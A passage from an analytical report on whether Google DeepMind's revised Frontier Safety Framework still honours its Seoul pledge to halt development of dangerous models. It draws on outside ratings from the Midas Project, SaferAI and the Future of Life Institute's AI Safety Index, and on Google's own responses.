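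A restricted release doesn't establish it either. Google can limit access to any model it chooses. If a model has reached Cyber uplift level 1, the small number of users counts in favour of accepting the risk, and a sufficiently small private release may not need a full capability assessment. Removing the guardrails for those users makes safety depend heavily on whom Google admits and how well they protect their access.

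Google could also put a model on hold without the public knowing. Version 3.1 does not require Google to announce a hold. Google still aims to inform governments of some unmitigated risks, but it does not promise to tell the public. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported that Argon came out after "months of delays" and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. Companies delay products for many reasons, so the report is not evidence that Google had stopped work on safety grounds.

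## How do outside reviewers judge the pledge, and what does the company answer?

Outside reviewers give Google middling marks for its safety policy, and one concluded that the company effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause. Google says it is fulfilling the Seoul commitments, but it does not appear to have publicly explained how the 2025 caveat fits with them.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

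The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. That day Tyler Johnston, who had just objected to Google's caveat, released the Seoul Commitment Tracker. In it, the Midas Project assesses the sixteen original signatories on five components of the pledge.

Nine days later, the Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The announcement did not include Google's grade, which could be no higher than a B-. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten but not the other seven, and gave no separate verdict on Google's promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model.

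It did credit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing risks that experts had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive alignment. But it found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete. That criticism matters more than the praise for commitment IV, because vague thresholds make it unclear when the ban applies.

Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take". He graded the policies as written, and as implemented where he had evidence. In February 2025 there was very little evidence of how any company would behave when it reached a threshold. It seemed to him that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, and he saw little sign of companies competing to be the safest.

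### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks more systematically, using 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They examined the wording so closely because new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Rules for stopping fall mostly under analysis and evaluation. A company first has to decide how much risk it will accept, then turn that into measurable thresholds, and then attach a specific response to each. Google skips the first step, so it has no firm basis for a decision to halt.

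The low marks all twelve companies received for stating a maximum acceptable risk bear more directly on the Seoul pledge than any company's total score, because a total reflects little of any single promise. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would make up about 1.5% of the score, and a company that deleted its only sentence on halting might lose no more than that. The real weights differ, but any score that combines dozens of practices has the same problem.

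### The AI Safety Index

The most direct criticism of Google's record on pausing comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The evidence includes version 3.1 of Google's framework but predates Gemini 4.

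Google DeepMind received a C overall, the same as in the previous edition, and a C for its safety framework. For the overall scores, 2.0 is a C and 4.0 is an A.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

The institute credits Google with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and the institute's reviewers approved of how the company matches security levels to capabilities. But one reviewer found that Google had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework. The institute advises the company to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

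The reviewer is right that the hold clause is gone, but "voided" suggests that Google once had a firm commitment, and neither version of the clause strictly required a hold. Still, METR also took the early wording seriously and counted it as setting conditions for halting.

The institute's summary refers to companies that have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause. "Weakened" describes Google better, because version 3.1 still sets conditions for accepting the risk of further development and external release.

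The index contains another reason to prefer it. Google has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to base their decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google would still set its own limits under the code, but the code calls for them to be clear and measurable. The institute is also asking Google to make the thresholds in its framework measurable.

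### Competitors, and who can say no

A reviewer also complained that, for every developer, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This describes version 2.0 of Google's framework well, because its conditional-adoption clause covered the whole framework. It is too broad for version 3.1, which takes competitors' conduct into account in its marginal-risk and comparable-security clauses.

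The institute's evidence sheet omits both clauses from its entries on Google's mitigations and monitoring, although they would have supported the reviewer's point. It also takes the names of the councils that approve response plans from version 2.0, because version 3.1 doesn't name them. The panel may therefore have judged Google partly on wording that the company had already replaced.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let competitors' conduct affect their decisions, but with more checks. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers only if the change does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other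 developers. Google leaves the equivalent judgement to a governance function it does not name.

The institute recommends that Google have a clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Clarifying who can make that decision may be a more useful recommendation than restoring the hold clause, because a commitment to pause would achieve little if only the executives who wanted the model finished could invoke it.

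### How much weight the index can bear

The institute assesses companies but also advocates for restrictions on AI development. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the report's conclusion, the institute urges companies to honour the promise to pause as "a genuine and unilateral red line". A panel that shares this view will naturally mark down a company that removes a hold clause.

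Outsiders also can't tell how much the missing hold clause lowered Google's grade, because reviewers chose their own weights within each area and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The safety-framework grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's work. The institute's own panel did the scoring, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so if SaferAI missed something in a company's policy, the panel may have missed it too.

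These points are a reason to rely more on a comparison of the framework's four versions than on the C grade. They don't undermine the finding about pausing, which readers can check by making that comparison.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made its clearest public claim to be keeping the Seoul commitments in a dispute over a part of them other than the pledge to halt development. In August 2025, a group of British politicians accused the company of publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro too late. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they called the delay a "failure to honour" the company's commitment and a breach of trust with governments and the public. They also objected that the first document Google released, a minimal "model card", had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that the company refused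 to confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. Google DeepMind confirmed to *Time* that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

These complaints concern transparency and testing. Besides its eight numbered paragraphs, the Seoul text lists current best practices that the companies affirm. According to the copy in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, these include external red-teaming for severe threats, in which outsiders try to make a model do harm, and public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations. A company could fail at both and still keep its promise not to build a model that is too dangerous.

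But late or sparse reporting makes that promise harder to check. Outsiders depend on safety reports to learn how close a model is to a threshold and what the company did about it. If the report comes out after the model, they cannot use it to object before the release.

According to Fortune, Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Version 2.0, then in force, still contained the conditional-adoption clause, so the company presumably saw no conflict between the clause and the pledge. It did not discuss whether there was one, and the politicians had not asked.

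The reply is weak evidence about commitment IV in either direction. If the risks of all Google's models had stayed below its thresholds, the company was complying, regardless of what it had written about competitors. The caveat would matter only if a model exceeded a threshold while less careful rivals continued developing theirs.

### Google's reasons for its revisions

In its explanations, Google repeatedly cites the need for common rules. Just before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind (2024) warned against conflicting national regimes, saying fragmentation "could inadvertently harm safety or innovation". It proposed that governments and companies agree on a roadmap for standard safety benchmarks.

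The company made a similar point in its collective-action argument for version 2.0. For version 3.0, it explained what it had added but not why it had removed two clauses. The Future of Life Institute points to compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU as another influence on the industry's recent revisions, noting that five companies, including Google, published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. This would help explain why version 3.1 has a firmer test for accepting risk, but not why Google hasn't restored the hold clause.

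Google evidently still regards the Seoul pledge as current. On 27 April 2026, ten days after publishing version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2026) cited its Frontier AI Safety Commitments when it announced a partnership with South Korea, one of the two governments that had received them.

It is less clear how far the company has put its framework into practice. The index lists implementation as "in progress" at Google and as substantially complete at Anthropic and Meta. Some of the gap may be due to new requirements, since the company revised the framework less than two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

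### Hassabis on a coordinated pause

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, spoke at a World Economic Forum session in Davos called "The Day After AGI". The Future of Life Institute cites the session as evidence that he supports a pause in frontier development. It groups his position with similar ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes all of them as heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company has offered to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

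A coordinated pause differs from the one in the Seoul pledge. Suppose Google found that it could not make a new model safe, while two competitors carried on with theirs. Commitment IV would require Google to stop work on that model even though its competitors had not stopped. Under a coordinated pause, no company would have to stop until all three had agreed.

Hassabis's position is compatible with the pledge, because a company can favour a general pause and also refuse to build a particular model it cannot make safe. A verified agreement would remove each company's fear of falling behind. But his support for such an agreement doesn't answer critics of the caveat, who want to know what Google would do without one.

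The caveat is easier to defend as a candid warning to governments if Google supports regulation that sets common rules. The index's reviewers doubted that it does. They saw a gap between Hassabis's public messages and Google's political conduct, and described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy".

The reviewers judge Google somewhat harshly, given that it signed the EU code, which Meta declined to do, and submitted a substantive report on its safety practices under a G7 scheme. But both steps were voluntary, and the reviewers were mainly concerned with Google's stance on binding laws.

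### The question Google has not answered

Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicly answered Johnston's question about whether the Seoul text lets a company abandon its promises if others are doing worse.

Google could have simply replied that the caveat applied only to particular safety measures, and that it would refuse to develop a model above its thresholds whatever its competitors did. It removed the caveat seven months later without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether it had changed its position or only its wording.
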